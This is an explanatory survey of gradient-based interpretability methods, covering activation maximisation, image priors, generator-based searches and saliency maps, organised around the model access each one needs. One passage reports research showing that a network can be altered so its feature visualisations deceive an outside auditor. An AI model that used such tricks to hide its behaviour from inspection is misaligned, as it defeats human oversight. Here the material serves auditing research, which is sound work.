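# Explaining deep networks without gradients: earlier methods and the access they assume

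## Access to a model: scores, activations and gradients

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into scores by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. The network's weights are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. Training sets them automatically, and a large network can have billions of them, so an engineer who reads them learns very little about why the network labeled one photograph "camel" and another "horse". Explainable AI, or interpretability, is the field that tries to explain such results.

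Researchers developed most methods for explaining deep networks on networks they had on their own machines, where they could read every number and compute any derivative. Many companies now offer their networks only through an API (application programming interface). The network stays on the company's servers, and customers send inputs and receive answers. An explanation method can work through an API only if the customer gets the numbers the method needs.

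### One image, from pixels to label

A greyscale picture enters the network as a list of brightness values, one per pixel; a colour picture has three values per pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these values by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that picture. Each later layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it. In a classifier, the last layer has one unit for each class, and the activations of these units are raw scores called logits, which can be negative or larger than 1.

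Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the example of a classifier that labels a two-by-two-pixel image as a cat, chicken or dog. The classifier outputs logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for the three classes. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, which gives 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the label is "chicken". Classifiers for real photographs differ mainly in size. The example classifier in *Concepts of Saliency and Explainability in AI*, a guide to the xaitk-saliency software package for explaining image models, returns 1,000 numbers, one for each kind of object.

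The textbook's classifier has a single layer, so it has no hidden units. Suppose it had two hidden units between the pixels and the chicken logit. This example uses invented weights and only two pixels, with brightness 0.8 and 0.2. The first unit computes 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 2.2. The second computes −2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −1.4, which is negative, so its activation is 0. The chicken logit is 1 times the first activation plus 4 times the second, or 2.2.

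### The gradient, and what it takes to compute one

The gradient of a score with respect to the input lists how fast the score changes as each input value changes. In the small network, raising the first pixel by 0.01 raises the chicken logit by 0.03, so the first entry of the gradient is 3. The second entry is −1, because raising the second pixel by 0.01 lowers the logit by 0.01. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient has 150,528 entries, one for each input value.

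Backpropagation computes every entry of the gradient in one backward pass. It starts from the chosen score and works back to the pixels, multiplying at each step by the weight on the connection and by the rate at which the unit responds to a small change. The first hidden unit is active and connects to the logit with weight 1, so it contributes 1 × 3 to the first pixel's entry and 1 × −1 to the second's. The second unit is off and stays at zero after a small change to either pixel, so it contributes nothing. The gradient is therefore (3, −1).

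Backpropagation needs both the weights, which it multiplies along the connections, and the activations, which show which units are off. Someone with only the weights could not tell that the second unit was off, so they would multiply along every connection and get 3 − 8 = −5 for the first pixel and −1 + 4 = 3 for the second, both with the wrong sign.

*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) points out that keeping intermediate values takes memory, which in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of operations in the program. But it makes computing the gradient much faster. On a test function with 50 variables, computing the whole gradient by a backward pass took about twice as long as evaluating the function once, compared with almost 29 times as long for nudging the variables one by one. The time for nudging, relative to one evaluation,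 keeps growing as variables are added, while the ratio for the backward pass barely changes. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, gives the general result, known as the Baur–Strassen theorem, that computing the gradient of a single score takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed for the score itself, however many inputs there are.

Training uses the same backward pass to compute the rates of change with respect to the weights, and the pass produces the rates for the input along the way. Anyone who runs the network can therefore get an input gradient with little computation and existing software, which largely explains why so many explanation methods start with one.

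### What goes missing between logits and probabilities

An API that returns scores often returns probabilities, which determine the differences between logits but not the logits themselves. Suppose a classifier returns (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the first logit exceeds the second by ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and the second exceeds the third by ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The logits could be (5.0, 2.7, 0.5), (3.0, 0.7, −1.5) or any other three numbers with the same gaps, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor.

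Suppose the first triple comes from a photograph and the second from the same photograph with a grey patch over one corner. The patch lowers every logit by two, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A customer who compares the probabilities will conclude that the corner was irrelevant.

Whether that is wrong depends on what the customer wanted to know. If the question was why the network chose chicken over cat, only the gap between the two logits matters, and the probabilities preserve it. The standard training objective also depends only on the gaps between logits, so training doesn't determine their common level, and it's fair to doubt that the level means much.

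A more practical difficulty is that each probability depends on all the logits. If the cat and dog logits in the textbook's example are lowered to −1 and chicken stays at 2.2, the probability of chicken rises from 0.69 to 0.92, although the evidence for chicken has not changed. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on synthesising images that activate a network's units, reports that the easiest way to raise a class probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely, and that raising logits instead gave better-looking images. It leaves open whether this is the cause, or whether the softmax is just hard to optimise through.

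Probabilities also saturate, so the images that a network classifies with near certainty are the hardest to explain from them. With the other logits held fixed, the derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which follows from the textbook's result that the derivative of −log p is p − 1. This derivative is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. If an edit to the image lowers the winning logit by 1, the probability falls from 0.9999 to about 0.9997, and an interface that rounds to three decimals shows 1.000 both times.

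Taking logarithms does not remove this flattening when p is near 1, because the derivative of log p with respect to the class's own logit is 1 − p, which is just as small there. It does help for improbable classes, where 1 − p is close to 1. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), removes the flattening everywhere, since it rises by exactly one unit for each unit of that logit. A customer can compute it from the probability alone if the interface returns enough digits.

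### Levels of access

The table lists what a user can obtain from a model, in rough order. The user can work out each row from the row above it, but never from the row below.

| What the user gets | What it makes possible | What is lost from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Running the model, exact gradients, everything below | |
| Activations | Seeing which hidden units respond to an input, and how strongly | The connections between units, and so the backward pass |
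| All logits | Following each class's score separately | The hidden units |
| All probabilities | Gaps between any two logits | The common level of the logits |
| A few top scores | Gaps between the listed classes | Every class off the list |
| A label or text only | Seeing whether the answer changed | All degrees of confidence |

The lower rows lose more information than they may seem to. A user who sees only the top five of 1,000 scores can work out the total probability of the other 995 classes but not the probability of each. If an edit pushes a class off the list, the user has no new score to compare with the old one. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a well-known language-model service of its time that returned only the five highest log-probabilities (logarithms of softmax probabilities) or sampled text. When a model returns only a label, its output is a step function of the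 input. The output stays constant until an edit is large enough to change the label, and its derivative is zero wherever it exists. A user who sees "chicken" before and after covering a patch can't tell whether covering it had no effect or nearly changed the label.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system's weights, activations and gradients, along with the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between, where a user sees some of the inner workings. The paper also describes de facto white-box access, in which an outsider can run any computation on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. Backpropagation requires the weights, but the person requesting a gradient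 need not hold them. A company could compute the gradient on its own servers and send back only the result.

Papers disagree on whether an API user who sees output probabilities has black-box or grey-box access. Casper and colleagues count sampling probabilities as grey-box information. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, do the same with log-probabilities, and place that access strictly between seeing the weights and seeing only final outputs. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes its setting as the strictest black-box one, although its method reads a classifier's output probabilities. It is probably clearest to call access black-box whenever the user sees only what the interface returns as output, and to say which outputs those are. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a black-box method will work on a given interface, since one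 that needs all 1,000 class probabilities will fail if the interface returns only a label.

### Two different questions

In an example from xaitk-saliency, a classifier gives a photograph of a kitchen a high score for "beach ball". To explain which parts of the photograph were responsible, a saliency map, or attribution, gives each part of one input a score for how much it mattered to one output. To find out what the beach-ball score responds to in general, researchers use activation maximisation, which searches for an input that makes the score as high as possible. The search might produce striped spheres, or it might produce sand and sea with no ball, which would be useful to know before trusting the classifier.

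The two questions place different demands on access. Someone making a saliency map already has the input and can learn a good deal by altering parts of it and watching the score. Activation maximisation may start from random noise and has to search the space of all possible images. A gradient helps greatly here because it shows which way to change every pixel at once. A researcher with white-box access can also maximise any hidden unit, while an API customer can maximise only the scores that the API returns and so cannot investigate what a unit in the middle of the network responds to.

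### Gradient-free, backpropagation-free, data-free, black-box

These terms describe separate properties, and a method can have one without the others. Authors often list them together as if they meant the same thing.

A backpropagation-free method makes no backward pass through the model, but it may still compute exact gradients. Forward-mode differentiation does this by carrying a second number alongside every value in the network, the rate at which that value changes. In the small network from earlier, suppose the first pixel has a rate of 1 and the second a rate of 0. The first hidden unit then has a rate of 3, the second is off and has a rate of 0, and the chicken logit has a rate of 1 × 3 + 4 × 0 = 3, which is the first entry of the gradient. A second run with the pixels' rates swapped gives the second entry, −1. The program can discard intermediate values along the way. But every step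 uses a weight, and the calculation also depends on the second unit being off, so it has to run inside the model's own code. An API customer therefore can't use forward-mode differentiation or backpropagation.

It is also slow, since a full gradient takes one run per input value: 150,528 runs for the photograph. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate the gradient with fewer runs. The method picks a random direction, computes the rate of change along it in a single forward run, and multiplies the direction by that rate. In the small network, the direction (1, 1) has a rate of 3 − 1 = 2 and gives (2, 2), while the direction (1, −1) has a rate of 4 and gives (4, −4). The average of these two estimates is (3, −1), the true gradient. The paper proves that the estimate is correct on average whenever the components of the direction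 are independent, with mean zero and variance one. A single estimate can still be far off when the input has many values.

A gradient-free method neither computes nor estimates gradients. One such method is to cover a patch of the photograph and measure the drop in the score, which requires only queries to the model. Another is to run 10,000 photographs through a network and keep the ones that most strongly activate a certain hidden unit. This requires access to the unit's activation, which the model's output doesn't include.

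Gradients can also be estimated with only black-box access. A customer can send an image, send it again with one pixel slightly brighter, and divide the change in the score by the change in brightness. In the small network, raising the brightness from 0.80 to 0.81 moves the logit from 2.20 to 2.23, which gives an estimate of 3. This method needs no backpropagation, but it still relies on gradients. In its simplest form, it takes one extra query for every input value. Casper and colleagues note that many attacks on AI systems use large numbers of queries to approximate gradients that white-box access would provide precisely and at once.

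A data-free method uses neither the model's training data nor a set of probing images. Synthesising a picture from noise with backpropagation is data-free but needs full white-box access, whereas sending holiday photographs to an API and sorting them by their beach-ball score is black-box but not data-free. Carnemolla and colleagues claim that *UNBOX* combines all the properties. In this method, a language model writes image descriptions, a separate image generator renders them and the classifier scores the results. The claim holds under the usual definition, since the user supplies no pictures. But the generator was trained on many pictures, and the search can find only images that the generator can produce.

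## Activation maximisation by gradient ascent

A researcher who collects the photographs that activate a unit most has to decide how many to keep and guess what they have in common, as Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. For example, a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or to the branch (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*). Erhan and his co-authors proposed synthesising the input instead, and named the technique activation maximisation.

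In symbols, the method looks for x* = argmax a(x), where a(x) is the unit's activation for the input x, and argmax means the input at which that activation is highest. No formula gives the answer for a deep network, so the method climbs towards it by gradient ascent:

new x = x + η × (gradient of a at x)

The step size η is a small number that the researcher chooses. Unlike training, activation maximisation leaves the weights alone and changes the image.

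### One step, and the steps after it

The two-pixel network from the previous section has a chicken logit of 2.2 at brightness (0.8, 0.2), and the gradient there is (3, −1). With a step size of 0.1, the search moves to (1.1, 0.1), where the logit is 3.2. It then runs the network forward and backward again to get the gradient at the new point, and takes another step. In a large network, the gradient has to be recomputed at each step because hidden units switch on and off as the image changes.

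In the small network, every step adds 1.0 to the logit, and the first pixel gets brighter without limit. To prevent such growth, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matched the average norm of the training examples. If the small network's image has to keep its original norm, rescaling shrinks (1.1, 0.1) to about (0.82, 0.07), and the logit is 2.39. With further steps, the image settles at about (0.78, −0.26), in proportion to the first hidden unit's weights of 3 and −1, with a logit of 2.61. A photograph can't have negative brightness, but Erhan and colleagues allowed such values because forcing their digit images into the valid range gave worse pictures.

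This is only a local maximum. A search that starts from (0.1, 0.8), where the first hidden unit is off and the second is on, ends near (−0.74, 0.37) with a logit of about 7.4. To test how much the start mattered, Erhan's group tried nine random starts per unit in networks trained on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This was no longer the case with 20 by 20 pixel patches, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the data were simple.

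They also stated the method's main condition, that it applies to any network in which one can compute these gradients. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) repeats the condition sixteen years later.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the technique to a classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, in 1,000 classes. Erhan's networks had learned without labels, so nobody knew in advance what any unit represented. In a classifier, each output unit corresponds to a named class, so a researcher can choose a class such as "goose" and generate an image that strongly activates its unit.

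Simonyan's group maximised S(I) − λ‖I‖² instead of fixing the norm, where S(I) is the class's logit for the image I and ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. This L2 penalty pulls each pixel towards zero, more strongly the further the pixel is from zero. With λ = 2, the search in the two-pixel network stops at (0.75, −0.25), where the pull of the penalty (2λ times each pixel value) cancels the gradient. The group had subtracted the average photograph from their training data, so an image of zeros represented the average photograph. They started the search from that image and added the average photograph back at the end.

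### Logits or probabilities

Simonyan and colleagues maximised a class's logit rather than its probability, because gradient ascent can raise the probability merely by lowering the logits of the other classes. They also tried maximising the probability, but the results were "not visually prominent". Most later work also used logits.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, suggested a different reason for the failure. The gradient of a class's probability p is p × (g − m), where g is the gradient of the class's own logit and m is the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient of log p is just g − m. In a network with 1,000 classes, a search that starts from noise may start with p near 0.001, which makes the gradient of p about a thousand times smaller than that of log p. Maximising p may therefore have failed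 because its gradient almost vanishes at the start, and the other classes may have had little effect. Nguyen and colleagues maximised log p in their own experiments, and it worked well.

Maximising log p also has an advantage over maximising the logit, because it favours features that distinguish the target class from similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that an image optimised for the logit of "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the two animals look alike. It can even activate "impala" more. Suppose both logits are 5, the other classes are negligible, and a step raises hartebeest to 7 and impala to 8. This step reduces log p even though it raises the hartebeest logit, because the probability of hartebeest falls from 0.50 to 0.27.

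Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, had the same problem with Indian and African elephants, whose synthetic images were almost impossible to tell apart. Maximising the softmax probability gave distinct patterns for the two, but they called this result preliminary and did not show the images.

Neither objective seems strictly better. The logit image includes everything that raises the class's score, including features it shares with other classes, while the log p image concentrates on what distinguishes the class. The log p objective also has a weakness late in the search, because its gradient fades as p approaches 1 and the logit's does not. API users who receive a probability can take its logarithm, so hiding the logits rules out less than the 2013 result suggests.

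### Why an unconstrained search ends in noise

In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues start a search from random noise and maximise the "bell pepper" unit of CaffeNet, a standard ImageNet classifier, with no other constraint. The network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained static. If the search starts from a photograph of a school bus instead, it can change the label to "ostrich" without visibly altering the bus.

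Gradient ascent can raise a logit without forming a recognisable shape, largely because an image has so many pixels. Suppose an image has 150,528 input values and the entries of the gradient have an average size of 0.001. Moving each value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the logit raises it by about 1.5, though nobody would notice the change to any one pixel. Each pixel moves independently of its neighbours, so the changes add up in the logit but don't form a shape. Training does little to prevent this, because the network learned from photographs and its scores for static were never checked.

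In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues treat a good synthetic image as one that maximises log p(class given image) + log p(image). The second term measures how plausible the image is, regardless of class. Without it, the search treats all images as equally likely, though hardly any of the possible arrangements of pixels look like photographs. An image prior is a constraint or generator that supplies this term. Simonyan's L2 penalty is a crude prior, equivalent to assuming that each pixel follows a bell curve around its average value.

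### Smoothing, blurring and shaking the image

Researchers first designed better priors by hand. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3 and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Subtracting it from the objective favours smooth areas with few edges. Blurring the image slightly at each step removes fine static before it builds up. Jitter shifts the image at random before each step, often along with small rotations and changes of scale, so a pattern builds up only if the unit responds to it in many positions. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new constraints to produce more recognisable images than earlier versions of the method.

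These priors operate on the image and don't use the studied model's internals. The method still needs the same access to the model, because the gradient of the activation must pass from the chosen unit through every layer below it to the pixels.

The results are clearer but often incoherent. The survey shows "bell pepper" images with pieces of shiny green skin scattered across the frame and no whole pepper. The network may have learned only the skin, or whole objects may be hard to assemble by altering pixels one by one. Starting from an average of real training photographs helps somewhat, but the method then requires training data.

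### Searching a generator's code

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs*, Nguyen and colleagues addressed the coherence problem by searching over codes of 4,096 numbers instead of pixels. Their method, DGN-AM (deep generator network activation maximisation), uses a second network, a generator, to turn each code into a picture. Two of them, Dosovitskiy and Brox, had already trained the generator to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the 4,096 activations in one of CaffeNet's later layers. Part of that training rewarded the generator for pictures that another network could not distinguish from real photographs.

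The search changes only the code. At each step, the generator produces a picture from the code, the studied model processes it, and the gradient passes back from the chosen unit through the studied model to the pixels, then through the generator to the code's 4,096 numbers. Changing one of these numbers alters many pixels together, which is why whole objects appear. The researchers also kept each number within the range that real photographs produce, which improved the pictures substantially.

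With this method, the images produced for lipsticks and table lamps looked almost like photographs. The same generator worked well for a network trained to recognise 205 kinds of places, such as ballrooms and jail cells, even though the generator was trained on ImageNet, which contains mainly objects. Picture quality fell when the studied model's architecture differed from CaffeNet's, and fell further for ResNet than for GoogLeNet, which is more similar to CaffeNet. The drop may have occurred because the generator suits some networks better than others, or because the gradient deteriorates through deeper networks. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

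Such realistic pictures could reflect what the generator has learned rather than what the network has. To test this, the researchers trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies. They cut the copied images into quarters and shuffled the pieces for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. They used the same generator throughout. The units for the altered classes produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, while the units for the ordinary classes generally did not.

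This is good evidence that the generator does not impose normal colours and shapes on everything. It is weaker evidence about content, because all three networks had CaffeNet's architecture, for which the generator worked best, and every altered picture still showed an ImageNet object. The generator may still add a plausible background or fail to draw something that the unit responds to. The researchers found that it drew the faces of people and animals poorly, even for units that respond to faces.

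### Denoising priors

DGN-AM also tends to produce the same picture repeatedly. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, different starting points led to nearly identical close-ups against a green background. These resembled the few photographs that activate the cardoon unit most, but the class is far more varied.

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* adds a learned prior over the code itself, using a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to receive a corrupted input and return a clean one. If R(h) is the cleaned version of a code h, the difference R(h) − h points from h towards more typical codes. For small amounts of noise and a well-trained network, this difference is proportional to the gradient of log p(h), the very quantity that a prior has to supply. Each step of the search is then:

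new h = h + ε₁ × (R(h) − h) + ε₂ × (gradient of log p(class)) + a little random noise

Of the two main terms, only the class term requires access to the studied model. It takes a forward and a backward pass through both the generator and the studied model, as in DGN-AM. R(h) takes only a forward pass through a network that the researcher owns.

Nguyen and colleagues found that a denoiser trained on codes alone did little better than DGN-AM. They got much more varied images when the denoising step used the generator to turn the code into an image and an encoder to turn that image back into a code. This version moved between different kinds of image much faster, even though ε₁ was only 0.00001, compared with 1 for ε₂. For a hidden unit that earlier work had identified as a face detector, it produced human faces, dog faces and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house.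 DGN-AM tends to settle on one type of image, so it would not have shown this variety.

The generator also limited the results. When the researchers swapped in a captioning network and searched for images that match a sentence, the method failed to produce good pictures of people or giraffes, neither of which is a category in the generator's training set. A viewer who didn't know this might conclude that the captioning network had not learned what a giraffe looks like.

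### Diffusion models and text prompts

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise over many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. *Diffexplainer* (2024) uses one as the generator in activation maximisation. According to *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), *Diffexplainer* optimises a soft prompt, a set of numbers used in place of words. The resulting images are realistic, but people cannot read the prompt.

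Their own method makes the search pass through actual words. BERT, a language model, fills in the blanks of a fixed sentence, and a soft prompt placed before the sentence influences which words it picks. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, draws a picture from the completed sentence, and the classifier under study scores the picture. The objective is log p for a class and the raw activation for a hidden unit. The gradient runs from the classifier's unit back through the classifier, the picture, Stable Diffusion, its text encoder and BERT to the soft prompt, which is the only thing that changes. Choosing a word is normally a discrete step with no useful gradient, so the method uses the Gumbel-softmax to make the choice differentiable.

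The gradient was too small after so long a path for the search to converge reliably. Carnemolla and colleagues added a shortcut that stores the best-scoring word so far for each blank and trains the soft prompt directly to make BERT predict it. In a study, 100 participants compared the pictures with heatmaps of the regions that mattered to the classifier. They preferred *DEXTER*'s pictures for matching concepts and context, and *Diffexplainer*'s for matching shape, texture and colour. This is roughly what one would expect, since *DEXTER* generates every picture from a few words. A classifier that relies on a texture with no common name may be hard to explain this way.

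The paper correctly describes the method as data-free and as requiring only the trained model. But the method needs access to the model's gradients, so a customer who can only send pictures to the classifier could not run it. *UNBOX*, from some of the same researchers, was designed to remove the need for gradients.

### How far the pictures can be trusted

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether the pictures reveal anything about how a network processes ordinary photographs. They first built networks for which the method gives misleading pictures. In one, they modified a classifier so that a unit responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a donut under activation maximisation. They did this by adding a small detector that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. The detector passes on the feather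 unit's signal if the input is a photograph and the donut unit's signal otherwise. Altering every unit in the last layer this way reduced the classifier's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second trick, which needs no detector, relies on the fact that synthetic images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. The researchers added units that stay inactive at normal levels and switch on above them. Activation maximisation then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, with no change in the network's accuracy. The researchers concede that such sabotage may rarely be plausible, but an outside auditor can't rule it out when the company being audited built the model.

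The more troubling experiment used an unaltered network, Inception-V1, with pictures made by the method of *Feature Visualization*. At every layer, Geirhos's group compared the activations produced by a class's synthetic picture with those produced by photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthetic pictures scored close to 0, about the same as photographs of a different class. The similarity rose only in the last third.

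Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic picture can differ in low-level features such as edges and colours, which early layers respond to, and still capture what matters. But the mismatch extends into middle layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. A picture from a strong generator might pass the test more easily because it resembles a photograph, but it would be harder to tell how much of the resemblance came from the studied model.

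They also proved a limit on what any such picture can guarantee. Suppose an investigator knows which input activates a unit most, which activates it least, and both activation values. The investigator can predict the activation for a new image by guessing the midpoint, which is wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two pictures guarantees a better prediction, because for any unit there is another with the same two extremes that behaves quite differently in between. The pictures don't even guarantee that the investigator can predict whether the new activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

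This worst-case result proves that a misleading unit can exist, but not that training often produces one. A picture can still be a useful clue, though not a guarantee. The paper recommends using the pictures to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and looking at real examples alongside them.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has largely kept the method and applied it to new targets. *SALVE* (2025) maximises features that a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, extracts from a model's activations. It still uses an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) searches for images whose activations point in the direction of a chosen concept, such as "boat". It reports that an unconstrained search often produces high-frequency artefacts, and uses random rotation, scaling and cropping to avoid them. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted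 Activation Maximization* (2025) applies the method to the human visual system. Gradients cannot be computed through a brain, so the search uses a neural network fitted to predict brain responses.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) ran repeated searches on a model of a brain region that responds to faces, and the run with the highest activation did not give the clearest face. The paper recommends choosing representative pictures by eye, and warns that the optimised pictures go beyond anything found in nature and may reflect adversarial quirks of the model. The DGN-AM researchers had also found no correlation between activation and recognisability, and had chosen their settings by picture quality. If people select the pictures that look right to them, their expectations become a further prior. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*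 (2026) says that hand-designed constraints may also introduce external biases, and proposes EnergyDPS to replace them.

### What the search requires of a model

All these versions need a gradient through the studied model at every step. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* ran its searches for 200 steps, which required 200 backward passes. An API customer who instead estimated each gradient by changing one value at a time would need about 30 million extra queries for an image with 150,528 values. Changing the 4,096 numbers of a generator's code would reduce this to about 820,000, because the customer can run the generator locally and query the API only with finished pictures. A prior can therefore save queries as well as improve pictures, although 820,000 is still far too many for most budgets.

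The search also requires access to the activation of the unit being maximised. Through an API, that unit can only be one of the network's outputs, and even some of those may be hidden. A search from noise usually starts with the chosen class ranked far down the list, so an API that returns only the top five classes gives no score to increase.

Activation maximisation usually uses logits, but it also works with log p. Rounded probabilities may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of logits, because rounding can hide the tiny gains in probability at the start of a search from noise.

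Finally, the viewer has to trust the prior or check its contribution some other way. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of such a check in their 2019 survey. They searched for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without any birds. The generator might have been bad at drawing birds, so they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch and gave the result to the network, which still described a bird. The search needed gradients at every step, but this check needed only one edited photograph and one query.

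## Saliency maps computed by backpropagation

Activation maximisation uses the input gradient to change an image. The gradient can also be computed once for an unaltered photograph, where its largest entries mark the pixels that most influence the class score. Simonyan and colleagues turned this gradient into a saliency map in the same paper where they generated images of ImageNet classes. Most later methods start from the same backward pass and alter it, repeat it or combine it with other values from inside the network.

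### From a Taylor expansion to a map

Simonyan's group began with a linear classifier, whose score for an image I is S(I) = w · I + b. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel value by its own weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but a linear function approximates its logit close to any one photograph I₀. The first-order Taylor expansion supplies this function:

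S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀)

Here w is the gradient of the logit at I₀. In the two-pixel network from the first section, the chicken logit near (0.8, 0.2) is 2.2 + 3 × (x₁ − 0.8) − 1 × (x₂ − 0.2). The formula is exact until a hidden unit switches on or off.

The saliency map consists of the absolute values of the entries of w, so the two pixels score 3 and 1. A colour pixel has three entries, and the map keeps the largest absolute value, so a pixel with gradients of 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue scores 0.05. One backward pass gives the map for one class. The group averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, which takes ten passes.

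To test the maps, Simonyan's group entered the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, that year's ImageNet contest, in which a program names the object in a photograph and draws a box around it. For each of the network's five most likely classes, they took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as a sample of the object's colours and the 30% with the lowest as a sample of the background's. They then used a colour segmentation program to separate the object from the background, and drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object. The top-5 error was 46.4%. The contest's winner had an error of 29.9%, but Simonyan's network was trained only on class labels, without boxes. The group's previous year's entry, an older kind of model trained with boxes, had an error of 50.0%.

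The maps therefore show roughly where the object is. The result is weaker evidence about individual pixels, because the segmentation program needed only a sample of colours from the map and found the outline itself. The group also didn't report how well the program would do if it started from the centre of each photograph, where the object usually is.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) point out in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* that the gradient of a linear classifier is w for every image, so it can't explain anything about a particular one. They consider fading a pixel towards black, which changes the score at a rate given by the gradient times the pixel's value, a quantity known as gradient × input. In the small network it is 2.4 for the first pixel and −0.2 for the second, which add up to the logit of 2.2. A pixel that is already black always gets zero, even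 if the network relies on its being black.

### Changing the rule at each ReLU

The function that replaces negative numbers with zero is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at units that are off, and two other methods change this rule:

| Method | The signal passes back through a ReLU if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | the unit was on |
| DeconvNet | the signal is positive |
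| Guided backpropagation | the unit was on and the signal is positive |

Zeiler and Fergus introduced DeconvNet and also devised a test that covers patches of the image and only requires querying the network. Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet handles convolution and pooling layers exactly as backpropagation does and differs only in its rule for ReLUs.

Suppose the two-pixel network has a third hidden unit that computes x₁ + x₂ = 1.0 and connects to the chicken logit with weight −2. The signals that reach the three hidden units are now 1, 4 and −2. The gradient includes the first and third units, which are on, and is (3, −1) + (−2, −2) = (1, −3). DeconvNet includes the first and second units, which receive positive signals, and gives (3, −1) + (−8, 4) = (−5, 3). Guided backpropagation includes only the first unit and gives (3, −1).

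Guided backpropagation thus leaves out the third unit's evidence against "chicken", and DeconvNet adds a contribution from a unit that was off. Many people find these pictures cleaner than gradient maps, but neither shows how the logit would respond to a small change in the pixels.

### A score that has stopped rising

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate a different weakness of gradients with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

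f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a saliency map assigns x no importance, although raising x from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1. Gradient × input doesn't help, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes, because 2 × 0 is still 0. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation give 0 even at x = 0.5, where the output is still rising, because both methods block the signal of −1 that reaches the ReLU.

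Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan's group proposed, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line between them and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 − 0 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output.

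A program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, using one backward pass per point. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the integral, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. The attributions should add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so the user can detect a poor approximation by checking their sum. In the one-input example, 20 points give 0.9 and 300 give about 0.99.

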